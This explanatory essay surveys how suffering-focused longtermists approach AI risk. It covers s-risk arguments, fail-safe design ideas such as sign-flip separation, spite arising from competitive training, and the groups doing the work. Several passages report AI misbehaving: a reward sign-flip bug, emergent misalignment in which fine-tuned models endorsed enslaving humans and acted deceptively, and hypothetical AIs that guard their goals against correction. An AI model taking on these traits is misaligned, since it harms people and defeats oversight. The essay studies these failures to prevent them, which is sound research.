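# How Suffering-Focused Longtermists Try to Shape AI: Methods and Evidence

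## What suffering-focused longtermists want from AI work

Longtermism is the view that present decisions should give heavy weight to the beings who will live in the far future, because they may vastly outnumber everyone alive today and our choices can affect how their lives go. Many longtermists belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money and working time do the most good. Most longtermists who work on artificial intelligence want to stop it from wiping out humanity. A smaller group fears that humanity or its machines will survive, spread beyond Earth and create huge numbers of suffering minds. They put preventing severe suffering ahead of creating happy lives, so they want AI work to do more than keep humans alive.

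### S-risks and their types

Their central term is *suffering risk*, or *s-risk*. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, defines s-risks as risks of events that "bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts", and later writers repeat this definition. "Significant" here means significant relative to all the expected future suffering that intelligent life from Earth could influence.

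Althaus and Gloor wanted to distinguish s-risks from existential risks, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2002 to cover both the extinction of Earth's intelligent life and the permanent loss of most of its potential. In their example, an event creates 10²⁵ unhappy individuals in a future with 10³⁵ happy ones. The happy outnumber the unhappy by ten billion to one, so humanity would not have lost most of its potential, but the event would still be an s-risk.

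*Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, by Anthony DiGiovanni, follows Tobias Baumann in sorting s-risks by how the suffering comes about. In an incidental s-risk, suffering is a side effect of something an agent does for other reasons. For example, a future civilisation might simulate the evolution of life in great detail to predict how aliens might behave. If the simulated animals can feel, many generations of them would suffer from hunger and predation. The operators would have no wish to hurt them, but removing the suffering would take effort and make the simulation less accurate. Philosophers dispute whether software can feel at all, but factory farming already causes suffering as a side effect. Farmers do not set out to make animals suffer, and the meat industry went from killing at least 10 billion land animals a year in 1970 to about 70 billion in 2020.

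An agential s-risk is one in which someone causes suffering intentionally. The clearest example is a sadistic dictator who gains control of advanced AI, uses it to make his rule permanent and punishes his enemies forever. AI systems in conflict might also create suffering as a tactic, even if none of them had it as a goal in itself.

Natural s-risks arise without any agent causing them. For example, animals on many other planets may suffer from predation and disease, with nobody able or willing to help them. If humans had brought the wildlife there, the same suffering would be an incidental s-risk. AI is least relevant to natural s-risks, mattering only because it may determine who later holds power and whether they care about such animals.

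### The moral views

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give preventing suffering, above all intense suffering, priority over creating happiness. Some of these views accept an act that adds suffering only if it also brings about a much greater amount of good. Others, including negative utilitarianism, hold that no amount of good can outweigh the worst suffering. The procreative asymmetry is the separate, narrower idea that creating a miserable life is bad, while creating a happy life is at best neutral. Someone can accept the asymmetry and still care as much about making living people happier as about relieving their pain. Classical utilitarians count happiness and suffering equally and accept neither position, so for them the prospect of a vast happy future can outweigh a small risk of a terrible one.

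These differences affect how much people value preventing extinction. Althaus and Gloor compare it to buying tickets in a lottery over possible futures: a few tickets win a utopia, many win a mixture of good and bad, and some win suffering on an unprecedented scale. The more a person cares about suffering relative to happiness, the worse the lottery looks. Althaus and Gloor would rather make the worst futures less likely than make human survival more likely. They do not want to obstruct people who work to prevent extinction, and they urge compromise because values differ and both camps gain from cooperating.

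### The case for putting s-risks first

DiGiovanni sets out the three premises the argument needs. The first is longtermism. Its moral claim, that future beings matter enormously, is easier to defend than its practical claim, that people alive now can predictably help them, because small improvements may fade or turn into harm over the centuries. DiGiovanni responds by looking for persistent states, which the world would not leave for a very long time once it had entered them. If events in the next few decades decide which of two such states the world enters, an altruist has to foresee decades rather than millennia, though she must still know which state is worse.

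AI matters here because an agent with settled goals has a reason to protect them. It judges every plan by its current goals, so it counts a successor with other goals as a bad result. An AI that beat its competitors and kept humans from changing it could therefore go on shaping the future by the same goals indefinitely. Longtermists call this lock-in.

The second premise is that reducing intense suffering belongs among the top priorities. Suffering-focused ethics implies this directly, but DiGiovanni also offers an argument for people who are unsure of their ethics. Nearly all moral views condemn extreme suffering but disagree about what makes a future good, so preventing the suffering is the safer choice. The philosopher William MacAskill instead concludes from the same uncertainty that we should keep humanity alive so that our descendants can work out what is right. DiGiovanni replies that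 futures with s-risks also tend to be ones in which human values have lost control, which destroys the chance to reflect just as extinction does. That seems right about a takeover by hostile AI, but it is less persuasive about a callous human civilisation, whose members could still change their minds.

The third premise is that the way to reduce the most suffering is to avoid the worst plausible outcomes. DiGiovanni rests it on two claims about the future. The first is that a large part of expected suffering comes from a fairly small set of causes that we can influence now. Otherwise there would be no particular event to prevent. The second is that moving from the worst futures to a middling one would prevent many times more suffering than moving from a middling future to one with none. In support of the second claim, he argues that richer and more capable descendants may well abolish disease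 and poverty without our help, and that a civilisation spread through space could contain far more suffering minds than Earth ever has.

The case for focusing on the worst futures depends on how likely they are, as some invented figures show. If a middling future contains 1 unit of suffering, and the worst future contains 1,000 units and has a 1 in 100 chance of happening, then turning the worst future into a middling one averts about 10 units in expectation (999 × 0.01). Abolishing the suffering in a middling future averts about 1. If the worst future has only a 1 in 1,000 chance, the two projects avert about the same amount, and at 1 in 100,000, abolishing the suffering in a middling future averts about 100 times as much.

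### How likely are the worst outcomes?

The main objection to the third premise is that such outcomes are too improbable to plan around. Nobody has observed an s-risk, and most agents want things other than suffering. *'S-risks'*, a 2022 profile from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, adds that agents generally seek happiness and avoid suffering, which may keep the risk low.

Althaus and Gloor reply that an s-risk does not depend on any one scenario. A powerful AI without compassion might create suffering as a by-product of its factories, simulations or workforce, and any one of these would be enough. Psychologists have found that people underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. Ten independent routes with a probability of 1% each give a combined probability of almost 10%. Althaus and Gloor cite evolution as a precedent, because it has no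 moral concern and produced a great deal of animal misery.

The arithmetic is sound, but the total is still tiny if each route is extremely unlikely. Ten routes with a one-in-a-million chance each add up to one in 100,000. Routes that share a cause, such as an uncaring AI taking control, also add up to less than independent routes would. Althaus and Gloor concede that an uncaring process could produce pleasure by accident too, which matters little to people who rank suffering first but a good deal to others.

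Published estimates do not settle how likely s-risks are. 80,000 Hours guesses that the chance of an outcome worse than extinction is "very low, much lower than risks of human extinction", but says in the same profile that nobody there knows how likely s-risks are. The answer depends heavily on how s-risks are defined. The profile's author thinks the future will very likely hold some suffering, potentially vastly more than Earth has seen so far, because it may hold so many more individuals. DiGiovanni, who wants more work on s-risks, also thinks the worst of them seem much less likely than extinction. Althaus and Gloor call the probability significant but hard to assess.

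None of these writers gives a number for the probability or derives it from a model. The only figure in the 2016 paper is a million-to-one ratio of future happiness to future suffering, which some prominent effective altruists had given Althaus and Gloor in private. They think it is far too high, but accept that the true ratio is probably above one if happiness and suffering count equally. These are all informed opinions, and weak evidence. Someone who allows no trade-off against extreme suffering can act on a very small probability. But for someone close to classical utilitarianism, the low guess is a good reason to work on preventing extinction first, and 80,000 Hours cites it as part of its reason for doing so.

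### Why alignment is not the whole job

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. People who worry about extinction usually consider it the central technical problem. DiGiovanni holds that solving alignment is neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks from AI.

Making AI follow people's intentions is not sufficient, because those people may have bad intentions or not care about the suffering they cause. An obedient AI could run an economy on the labour of digital minds (computer-based systems that may be able to suffer) if its owners did not care about those minds. It would also obey a cruel ruler. Partial progress on alignment might even raise the chance of a near miss, an AI that is almost aligned but wrong in a way that produces great suffering.

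Preventing an AI's worst behaviour may not require full alignment. Most goals that an AI might acquire by mistake have nothing to do with suffering, so a disobedient AI need not be malicious. Coarse steering may be enough, such as keeping an AI from becoming spiteful or teaching it to settle disputes without threats, and DiGiovanni thinks that this may be easier than full alignment. But on Althaus and Gloor's account, an AI that is indifferent to suffering would still create suffering minds for even the slightest benefit to its goals. The claim that alignment is unnecessary therefore holds better for agential s-risks than for incidental ones.

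Alignment research still does some good on this view, since an uncontrolled AI might cause suffering in pursuit of its plans and start destructive conflicts. But because alignment research could also do harm, DiGiovanni concludes that it is unlikely to be a robust way of reducing s-risks.

Suffering-focused and other longtermists agree on much of the practical work. Both want AI companies to guard their systems against theft, avoid racing one another and understand why models turn out badly. The Center on Long-Term Risk is a London charity that works on worst-case risks from advanced AI. According to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), its staff helped discover emergent misalignment, in which a language model that learns a narrow flawed task then behaves harmfully on unrelated ones, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have followed up the finding. The charity has also told donors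 that former summer fellows have gone on to general AI safety organisations such as Redwood Research (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2023).

The distinctive work of suffering-focused longtermists addresses risks other than extinction. The Center's staff have tested whether training a model on zero-sum games makes it spiteful in general. They are also drafting policies for AI companies on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes in how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies. Someone concerned only with extinction would have less reason to fund either project, or to ask whether digital minds can suffer.

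### Who does the work

Very few people do. 80,000 Hours put the number working explicitly on s-risks at fewer than 50 worldwide in 2022.

The Center on Long-Term Risk puts most of its current effort into two agendas, one on the personas of language models (bundles of correlated traits that a model can express) and one on safe Pareto improvements, according to its *Research* page. Volunteers started the organization in July 2013, and it spent $28,422 in 2014. It became an independent British charity at the end of 2021, after years as a project of the Swiss Effective Altruism Foundation. According to its *Transparency* page of October 2026, its funders include individual donors and institutions such as Macroscopic Ventures and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and a funding shortfall made its 2023 budget significantly smaller than the previous one. Its executive director stepped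 down in January 2025, and one of his two successors left that August. For 2026 it sought another $400,000 to reach its funding target. The money was meant to pay for up to three empirical researchers, one conceptual researcher, a community coordinator and computing, and to keep twelve months of reserves.

The Center for Reducing Suffering writes about suffering-focused ethics and s-risks in general and runs an introductory fellowship. The Center for Reducing Suffering (2025) reported a historical budget of about $125,000 a year and expected to need at least $200,000 in 2026, with $75,000 in reserve. Seven people worked there, the equivalent of about five full-time staff, and one of the founders drew no regular salary. All its money comes from individual donors, and half of the $200,000 goal would go toward retaining key staff, according to *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (Center for Reducing Suffering,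 2025).

The Sentience Institute focuses on public attitudes. The LessWrong forum entry *Risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks)* lists it among groups that reduce s-risks by widening moral concern, so that future societies and AI systems are less likely to use animals or digital minds without regard for their suffering. Janet Pauketat's *2025 End of Year Summary* (2026) describes the institute's main work as research on digital minds, including a nationally representative survey of what people think about AI sentience.

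Forethought, a longtermist institute without a suffering focus, planned to spend $4.1 million in 2026 on about 13 full-time staff, according to its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025). That is about twenty times the minimum that the Center for Reducing Suffering expected to need. Althaus and Gloor regard the field's neglect as a reason to join it, since the easiest opportunities may still be available. Neglect also means that few people are there to find mistakes.

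### What an intervention has to show

DiGiovanni borrows from MacAskill two conditions that any effort against s-risks must meet. The outcome it targets must be contingent, meaning that it would be different without the near-term effort. The change must also be persistent, meaning that later events do not easily undo it. Lobbying against space settlement, for instance, may fail the first condition if people who favour settlement lobby harder in response.

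It also matters whether anyone has shown that the intervention meets the conditions, and whether they did so by argument, by experiment or in practice. An argument can show that a method would work if its assumptions held. An experiment can show that it works on the models and tasks tested in the laboratory. Showing it in practice would require that a company had adopted the method and that it had changed how deployed systems behave.

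Experiments on emergent misalignment provide evidence of contingency but not of persistence. In the experiments that the Center on Long-Term Risk describes, models gave harmful answers in up to half of cases after narrow training, so developers' choices clearly affect whether a model shows malicious traits. The experiments did not test whether a trait that developers remove today would stay absent through later rounds of training and in a far more capable successor.

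## Designing AI so that its failures do not cause mass suffering

Most AI safety researchers try to make AI systems do what people want. Worst-case AI safety aims more narrowly to keep AI systems from causing suffering on a vast scale, whether or not people manage to give them the right goals. Gloor (2016) gave an early outline of the idea in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, and Tobias Baumann developed it two years later in *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*.

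### Why avoiding the worst may be easier

Gloor argues that several things have to go right for a very good future. The right people must build the first AI that can dominate its rivals, know how to give it the values they choose, and describe those values well. They may also need to get its decision theory right, meaning the rules by which it chooses between actions. If each of these four conditions independently had a 50% chance of holding, the chance of all four holding would be about one in sixteen. Someone who only wants to avoid the worst futures can miss several of them and still succeed, because many kinds of failure involve little suffering. Gloor concludes that avoiding a set of bad outcomes should be easier than achieving one specific good one.

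Baumann cautiously agrees. He thinks the work is plausibly "somewhat more tractable" than alignment, but says that nobody knows how large the difference is. The hard part of AI safety might be getting any reliable guarantee about what an advanced AI will do. If so, guaranteeing that an AI will not behave terribly would be about as hard as guaranteeing that it will behave well. Neither writer has evidence that settles the question.

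Baumann also argues that companies have a commercial reason to build AI that does what their customers ask, so alignment will probably attract more workers as AI improves. He sees no similar incentive to guard against unlikely outcomes that involve mass suffering, so he expects this work to stay neglected.

In his view, an advanced AI should not create suffering as a means to its goals, and its conflicts with other agents should not escalate into very bad outcomes. He distinguishes this worst-case safety from fail-safe design, which covers only measures that limit the damage if alignment fails. Giving a well-aligned AI a surrogate goal, an added goal meant to draw threats away from its original goals, would count as worst-case safety but not as fail-safe design.

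### How a near miss happens

An AI that picks up its goals by accident may cause suffering while pursuing them, but it will probably not seek suffering. The standard example is an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips, and making minds suffer more would not produce more paperclips.

Alignment researchers try to move AI away from goals like this and towards human ones. An AI that promotes people's welfare must choose its actions by some internal standard for how well minds are doing. If its developers get most of this right but make one mistake, they have built a system whose goal concerns minds and which may have a reason to create a great many of them, and whether those minds are happy depends on the part that went wrong.

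Brian Tomasik, whom Gloor credits with the central idea of the 2016 paper, describes two such mistakes on his website, Reducing Suffering. In the first, which he calls SignFlip, an AI contains a perfect description of human values, V, and humans tell it to maximise V. A cosmic ray or a programmer's mistake reverses the sign, so the AI minimises V instead. The better the description, the more precisely the AI can find what humans most want to avoid.

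Tomasik hopes the example is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory would deal with the cosmic ray, and independent teams could check one another's specification of the goal. But he points out that people do make such mistakes. In 2016 an aide to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign told colleagues that a hackers' email was "legitimate" when, by his own account, he had meant to type "illegitimate". The typo did harm that a reply of gibberish would not have done.

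In Tomasik's other example, MisconfiguredMinds, humans ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures. The AI's idea of a happy mind is slightly off, so it creates vast numbers of creatures with something like severe depression or anxiety. This would be terrible, but much less bad than SignFlip, because the AI is not trying to make anyone suffer.

SignFlip matters to Tomasik because there is far less suffering than there could be. If the future will by default contain one millionth of the suffering that is physically possible, an AI that opposes suffering can prevent at most that one millionth, while an AI with the sign reversed would create nearly all of the rest. By this calculation, building opposition to suffering into an AI does more harm than good if the chance of a reversal exceeds one in a million. Tomasik calls it simplistic and does not commit to its conclusion.

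He also doubts that near misses are worse overall than complete failures. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might have learned enough about human values to avoid the worst agony, whereas a paperclip maximiser's goals would not rule out simulating animals being eaten alive. A near-miss AI might also misunderstand which things can feel and so create fewer minds than a fully aligned one. The case for treating near misses as a special danger therefore depends mostly on mistakes like SignFlip, which is a less realistic example than MisconfiguredMinds but a more severe one.

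### The sign error at OpenAI

A sign error of this kind has happened on a small scale. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes experiments at OpenAI in which people compared samples of a language model's text. The researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, and then trained the language model to produce text that the reward model scored highly. The training objective also included a KL penalty, which kept the language model's output close to ordinary text.

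While reorganising their code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model sought low ratings while still writing natural language. The researchers had told their human raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon produced only such text, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep while this happened and noticed only when training had finished. They suggested letting any rater halt a training run, as workers at Toyota can stop the production line by pulling a cord.

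DiGiovanni cites this as a low-stakes case of a near miss. It shows that an ordinary programming mistake can make a system pursue what its designers marked as worst. But the model could only write text, and it could not hide the problem or resist correction. A similar bug could cause an s-risk only if it survived testing in a system too powerful for anyone to correct afterwards.

Training on human preferences has since become routine, and researchers have studied reversed preferences in more detail. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, call flipped labels "ubiquitous" in the collection of human feedback and propose a training method that estimates how likely each label is to be wrong. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) measures the damage these labels do. Its baseline is direct preference optimization (DPO), a newer technique that trains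 the language model directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. With 10% of the labels deliberately flipped, the DPO model beat one trained on clean labels in 45.9% of comparisons. With 30% flipped, it won only 34.5%. A corrected method that gives less weight to suspect labels won between 53.4% and 55.1% of comparisons at every rate of flipping.

These methods help when some of the labels are wrong. But the 2019 bug reversed everything, and a dataset with every label reversed looks just like one from people who want the opposite. DPO does not remove the danger, because if a programmer swapped the preferred and rejected answers throughout the data, the model would learn the reversed preferences. DPO's built-in pull towards the original model would also help keep its text fluent. The best protection is still for someone to read samples of the output during training.

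### Does alignment work raise the risk before lowering it?

If near misses come from partly successful alignment, more alignment research could make them more common. Tomasik compares this to the Laffer curve, on which a government raises no revenue at a tax rate of 0% or 100% and the most at a rate in between. With no alignment research there would be no near misses, because nobody would have pointed AI at human values. Perfect research would also prevent them, so the risk is highest somewhere in between.

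His curve shows only the risk of near misses, and he says that total suffering need not follow the same path. To see when it would, suppose that the future contains 0 units of suffering if AI is aligned, 1,000 if there is a near miss, and 10 if there is a wide miss, meaning an AI whose goals have nothing to do with human values.

| Alignment effort | Aligned | Near miss | Wide miss | Expected suffering |
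|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 10% | 1% | 89% | 18.9 |
| Moderate | 40% | 3% | 57% | 35.7 |
| Great | 95% | 0.5% | 4.5% | 5.45 |

As effort increases, expected suffering almost doubles before it falls to less than a third of its starting level. The rise depends on how much worse a near miss is than a wide miss. Going from little to moderate effort raises the chance of a near miss by 2 percentage points and lowers the chance of a wide miss by 32, so expected suffering rises only if a near miss is more than 16 times as bad. If a near miss contains 100 units of suffering instead of 1,000, the totals fall steadily as effort increases, from 9.9 to 8.7 to 0.95. They also fall steadily if a wide miss contains 100 units and a near miss 1,000, from 99 to 87 to 9.5. Someone who expects an indifferent AI to run huge numbers of suffering workers and simulations therefore has less reason to worry about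 the rise.

The chance of a near miss also has to grow quickly enough. If moderate effort raised it only from 1% to 1.3%, while the chance of alignment still rose to 40%, expected suffering would stay at about 18.9.

Changing the figure for aligned AI affects the other end of the curve. If an aligned future contains 20 units, perhaps because human owners mistreat digital minds, the totals become 20.9, 43.7 and 24.45. Even great effort then leaves more expected suffering than little effort.

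The effect of extra alignment work also depends on how much is already being done. If the risk of the worst failures first rises and then falls as effort increases, extra work that starts from a moderate level only lowers the risk. Companies already have commercial reasons to align their systems, so altruists cannot choose a world in which nobody tries. In the discussion below Baumann's essay, one commenter argues that the worst failures would not arise if nobody had ever attempted alignment. The person replying doubts this, since a completely misaligned AI is dangerous too, and adds that it is unclear whether extra effort now makes near misses more or less likely.

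Writers who put suffering first tend to call alignment work uncertain rather than harmful. Gloor's *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* (2018) rates it "(Probably) positive" for people with such values, but with widely varying possible results. One benefit is that an AI that cared about suffering would make some sacrifices to prevent it, for example by running fewer or less detailed simulations. Gloor expects that the vast majority of flawed attempts at alignment would cause no more suffering than an unaligned AI would, though a few might be exceptionally bad.

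DiGiovanni adds that an AI with ordinary human values might be especially inclined to spread sentient life through space without preventing serious suffering in it. Gloor fears that people might settle on a definition of suffering for an AI's goals too early, and so leave out kinds of minds they would have cared about after more thought. These concerns don't mean that altruists should oppose alignment research, but they give someone focused on suffering a reason to prefer alignment methods that are unlikely to fail in the worst ways.

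### Keeping designs far from the worst outcomes

The most developed proposal of this kind is *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017), by the alignment theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He uses "hyperexistential risk" to mean an AI whose effects would be worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He proposes that developers keep an AI's design far from any design that would have such effects, so that no single error could turn one into the other. An AI that maximises a complete description of human values breaks this rule, because a single flipped sign would make it minimise them. Other agents could also use its goals to identify exactly what it would least like to happen, and threaten it with that.

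Yudkowsky considers a simple patch in which the designers add a term, W, to the AI's goals. W makes some harmless event count as the worst possible outcome, such as the creation of a piece of paper with a particular meaningless string written on it. If the sign of the goals then flipped, the AI would fill the universe with these pieces of paper instead of bringing about people's worst fears.

He explains that this would fail because nobody would write that string on paper if the AI's own goals did not mention it. The AI would work out that W is the only thing that makes the dreaded event likely, and would delete W when it built its successor. So he suggests choosing an event that nobody minds but that would happen now and then anyway. The weight on W would then have to be set carefully. If it were too heavy, the AI would spend all its effort preventing a trivial event, and if it were too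 light, an AI with its sign flipped would prefer to attack what people value.

Yudkowsky prefers that an AI's goals leave out any description of what makes some outcomes worse than death. An early advanced AI could carry out limited tasks and avoid every large effect on the world that its operators had not approved. It would avoid terrible effects along with the others, without its goals having to describe them, so reversing those goals would not point to anything worse than a world turned into paperclips. For the same reason, he thinks the first such systems should not try to learn human values in general. If they learn from examples that people have labelled, the people should give death and fates worse than death the same label, "bad".

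The OpenAI bug fits this advice well. The raters were told to give very low scores to one kind of text in particular, and the reversed model produced that kind. Had the raters given every unacceptable text the same low score, the reversed model would still have written bad text, but the training would not have singled out one kind as the worst.

Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can apply the rule to ordinary catastrophes, because any AI powerful enough to save the world is also close to one that could destroy it. He argues that it is practical to stay well away from fates worse than death, because they are a much narrower set of outcomes that an AI would have to single out to bring about.

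The rule is harder to follow with language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing, including detailed accounts of cruelty. Developers cannot easily keep a model ignorant of what people dread. At most, they could keep that knowledge out of the model's goals, and they would need a reliable way to identify a trained model's goals to check that they had succeeded. Emergent misalignment after narrow training suggests that a small change can make a model behave much worse than it normally does. Yudkowsky presents separation as a design principle and reports no system built on it.

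### Other fail-safe ideas

Gloor's 2016 paper lists several ways to make AI failures less bad. One is a backup goal, a simple and unambitious goal that would take over if the AI's main goal failed certain safety tests. People with different values would have to agree on the tests, and the switch would have to work in conditions where the rest of the design had failed.

Another proposal is a dummy goal, for researchers who do not expect their experimental systems to become dangerous. They would run early experiments with a goal that is easy to program, is useful for measuring progress, and would lead to a tolerable outcome if the system unexpectedly became far more capable. Gloor acknowledges that the main difficulty is that designers who take no safety precautions might not bother with a dummy goal.

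Gloor also asked which kinds of uncontrolled AI would cause the most suffering. An AI trying to make as many paperclips as possible would use almost all its resources to make them, while one trying only to protect a single paperclip would need few resources for that and could use the rest for factories, research and simulations that might help in some small way. If the suffering comes from such side projects, an AI with easily satisfied goals could cause more of it. Reinforcement learners, which train by trial and error to earn a reward signal, might behave this way if they learned to seize control of the signal. Gloor therefore suggested concentrating safety work on them, including on ways to interrupt them safely, provided that this did not speed up their development.

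The reasoning is ingenious, but it depends on guesses about what such an AI would do with its spare resources. Gloor himself notes that an AI with modest goals may be easier to compromise with, which complicates the argument.

He presented all these ideas as preliminary and did not report trying to build or test any of them. In a comment on Baumann's essay, a writer who refers to the 2016 ideas as his own, evidently Gloor, calls most of them "inapplicable" and too "clumsy" compared with the best work on alignment. He prefers research on bargaining and threats, and on using AI to carry out a decisive task safely without first specifying all of human values.

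### Who is best placed to do the work

Gloor has since argued that alignment researchers are better placed than the s-risk community to find such safeguards. He and the other founders of the s-risk field chose it because their moral views made s-risks overwhelmingly important to them, not because they knew how to build AI. A measure such as separation only works if someone understands how advanced systems learn and represent their goals, which alignment researchers already study. He asks people interested in long-term strategy to watch for chances to reduce s-risks, and warns them not to assume that specialists are already handling the problem.

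Another reader of Baumann's essay goes further and disputes his claim that it would be a "striking coincidence" if alignment work also turned out to be the best way to reduce s-risks. Computer scientists often solve unrelated problems with the same tools, the reader argues, as when a search engine answers very different queries with one set of algorithms. The reader adds that methods for giving an AI any chosen goal could also be used to make it avoid causing suffering. A respondent concedes that alignment methods are general in this way, but expects people to use them for human values or commercial aims, not for reducing s-risks.

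Gloor's proposal faces the same difficulty. Alignment researchers have the skills, but many do not share the moral views that would lead them to work on s-risks. He also concedes that it may be too early to design specific safeguards, because nobody yet knows how the most powerful AI systems will work.

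## Keeping malicious traits out of AI systems

Today's language models sometimes pick up malicious traits in training, so researchers can study the problem without waiting for more powerful AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk focuses its experiments on it, hoping to learn how models acquire these traits and how developers can prevent this.

### Why malice is worse than indifference

An AI disposed to make its enemies suffer would, unlike a paperclip maximiser, have a reason to keep them alive. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* (2026), Niels Warncke, who leads the Center's experiments, argues that powerful AI with such a disposition could produce outcomes much worse than the destruction of everything of value. If AI ends up misaligned, he would rather it be indifferent than malicious.

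He uses the term "s-risk conducive properties" for traits that would make a powerful AI more likely to create suffering deliberately. His main examples are spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness, and cruel human rulers show what these traits can lead to. The Center used to study them mainly as causes of suffering in conflicts between AI systems. It now also considers AIs that would want to cause suffering outside any conflict, and has moved from measuring the traits to studying how training produces them.

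In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define spite as wanting to frustrate other agents' preferences for its own sake, at least under some conditions. A spiteful AI might be hostile to everyone, to one group, or only to those it believes have wronged it. Punishing someone purely to deter future harm is not spite, and people may want an AI to do it. A test for spite therefore has to show why the AI punishes, as well as whether it does.

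Spite also reduces how much an AI loses by fighting. Suppose two AIs can split 100 units of resources evenly, or fight, which destroys 20 units and gives each an even chance of taking the rest. Fighting gives each AI 40 units on average instead of 50, so an AI that cares only about its own share loses 10. An AI that also counts each unit its rival holds as half a unit lost values the split at 25 and the fight at 20, so it loses only 5. If it minds its rival's gains as much as it values its own, it loses nothing by fighting.

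Macé and colleagues focus on preferences because an agent tends to protect its own goals. If developers can make an AI less spiteful while they still influence it, the change might last even if alignment fails. Reducing spite would not prevent incidental s-risks, which can arise without malice.

### Malice learned from people

A language model first learns to predict a vast amount of human text, and so learns how many kinds of people and characters behave. According to Warncke, traits that go together in the text form personas inside the model, and the later training that makes it a helpful assistant mostly recombines these personas. Reinforcing one trait can therefore bring out others that usually accompany it, including some that nobody trained.

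Stories about malicious AI add to the accounts of cruelty in the text used to train AI systems. Macé and colleagues note that people rarely want to harm others unconditionally, but that the desire for revenge is nearly universal. In economic games, people pay to punish partners they know they will never meet again, which deterrence cannot explain. Some religions have taught that sinners are condemned to eternal torment. An AI might acquire retaliation as a goal if it is trained to imitate people who retaliate even when it does them no good, or to win their approval.

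In humans, malicious traits tend to occur together. A comment on *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* suggests that the same may hold for AI, so work against spite might also reduce sadism or psychopathy. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) used questionnaires, moral dilemmas and games to study narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) in 318 people. They identified pleasure at other people's pain as a central link between the three traits.

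They then fine-tuned language models, giving already trained models further training, on items from psychologists' questionnaires. Training on as few as 36 items changed the models' behavior on other tests to resemble that of people with these traits. Because the researchers were trying to produce the traits, the experiment shows how easily a model can take on a malicious persona, but not how often ordinary training gives it one.

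### Malice learned from competition

An AI might also become spiteful because spite wins. Economists have studied this possibility with evolutionary models in which natural selection acts on what agents want. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton (2022), in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, start from a game in which two players each choose a number, *a*. Player 1's payoff is

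*u*₁ = *a*₁(*κa*₂ + *m* − *a*₁),

where *m* is a positive constant and *κ* (kappa) describes how each player's choice affects the other. If *κ* is negative, a player who chooses a higher number hurts the other. Each player acts to maximise *u*₁ + *αu*₂, its own payoff plus *α* times the other's. An altruist has a positive *α*, an egoist has an *α* of zero, and a spiteful player has a negative one. Evolution rewards only the payoff *u*. The economist Alex Possajennikov showed in 2000 that the stable value is *α* = *κ*/(2 − *κ*), so selection favours spite whenever *κ* is negative and altruism whenever it is positive.

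For example, if *m* is 12 and *κ* is −1, the stable *α* is −1/3, and the game gives these results:

| Players | Numbers chosen | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Two egoists | 4 and 4 | 16 and 16 |
| Spiteful player and egoist | 4.8 and 3.6 | 17.28 and 12.96 |
| Two spiteful players | 4.5 and 4.5 | 13.5 and 13.5 |

The egoist knows that the spiteful player will choose a high number, so it does best by choosing a lower one. A single spiteful player among egoists therefore earns 17.28, while the egoists earn 16 from each other. This makes spite spread. Once everyone is spiteful, each player earns 13.5, less than the 16 they earned as egoists, but a lone egoist among them would earn only 12.96.

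The result depends on players being able to see one another's preferences, because spite can't intimidate an opponent who doesn't see it. It also assumes that players always respond to their opponent's preferences. DiGiovanni and colleagues add players who choose a fixed number whatever their opponent wants, and show that spiteful or altruistic players are then no longer the only stable outcome. If players are also penalized for reasoning about an opponent, a fixed choice wins when there is only one game, and the population ends up behaving like egoists. But in simulations with many different games, tailoring a fixed choice to each one can be penalized more than reasoning from a single set of preferences, and spite or altruism can become stable again.

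DiGiovanni and colleagues wanted to explain altruism in humans and did not train any AI. Their model makes it plausible that competition can select for spite, but language models do not evolve by having offspring. The more direct danger is that developers might train several AIs together and keep whichever scores highest. Macé and colleagues point out that harming a rival then helps an AI as much as raising its own score, even if no AI can see another's goals. Training might also fail to correct excessive punishment. If every AI cooperates to avoid endless retaliation, the retaliation never happens, so training never penalises its severity.

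Macé and colleagues suggest selecting AIs on absolute instead of relative scores, and replacing zero-sum games with other tasks that teach the same skills. They also suggest rewarding AIs for benefiting others, searching for situations that provoke spite, and filtering spiteful examples out of human demonstrations. They acknowledge that developers will want to know that these measures don't make their systems much less capable.

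The Center on Long-Term Risk described its 2025 experiments with constant-sum games, in which one player's gain is always another's loss, as unpublished. It lists no paper on whether such games teach language models spite among its research from 2025 and 2026. As far as this record shows, nobody has published a direct test, so the case that competitive training would make an AI spiteful still rests on theory.

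### Malice spreading from narrow training

The experiments on emergent misalignment are much more developed. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues, including staff of the Center on Long-Term Risk, fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure, then asked them questions unrelated to programming. The models claimed that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and behaved deceptively. A later version of the paper in *Nature* reported that up to 50% of answers were misaligned in some conditions. The effect appeared in several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, but the models behaved inconsistently and sometimes seemed well aligned.

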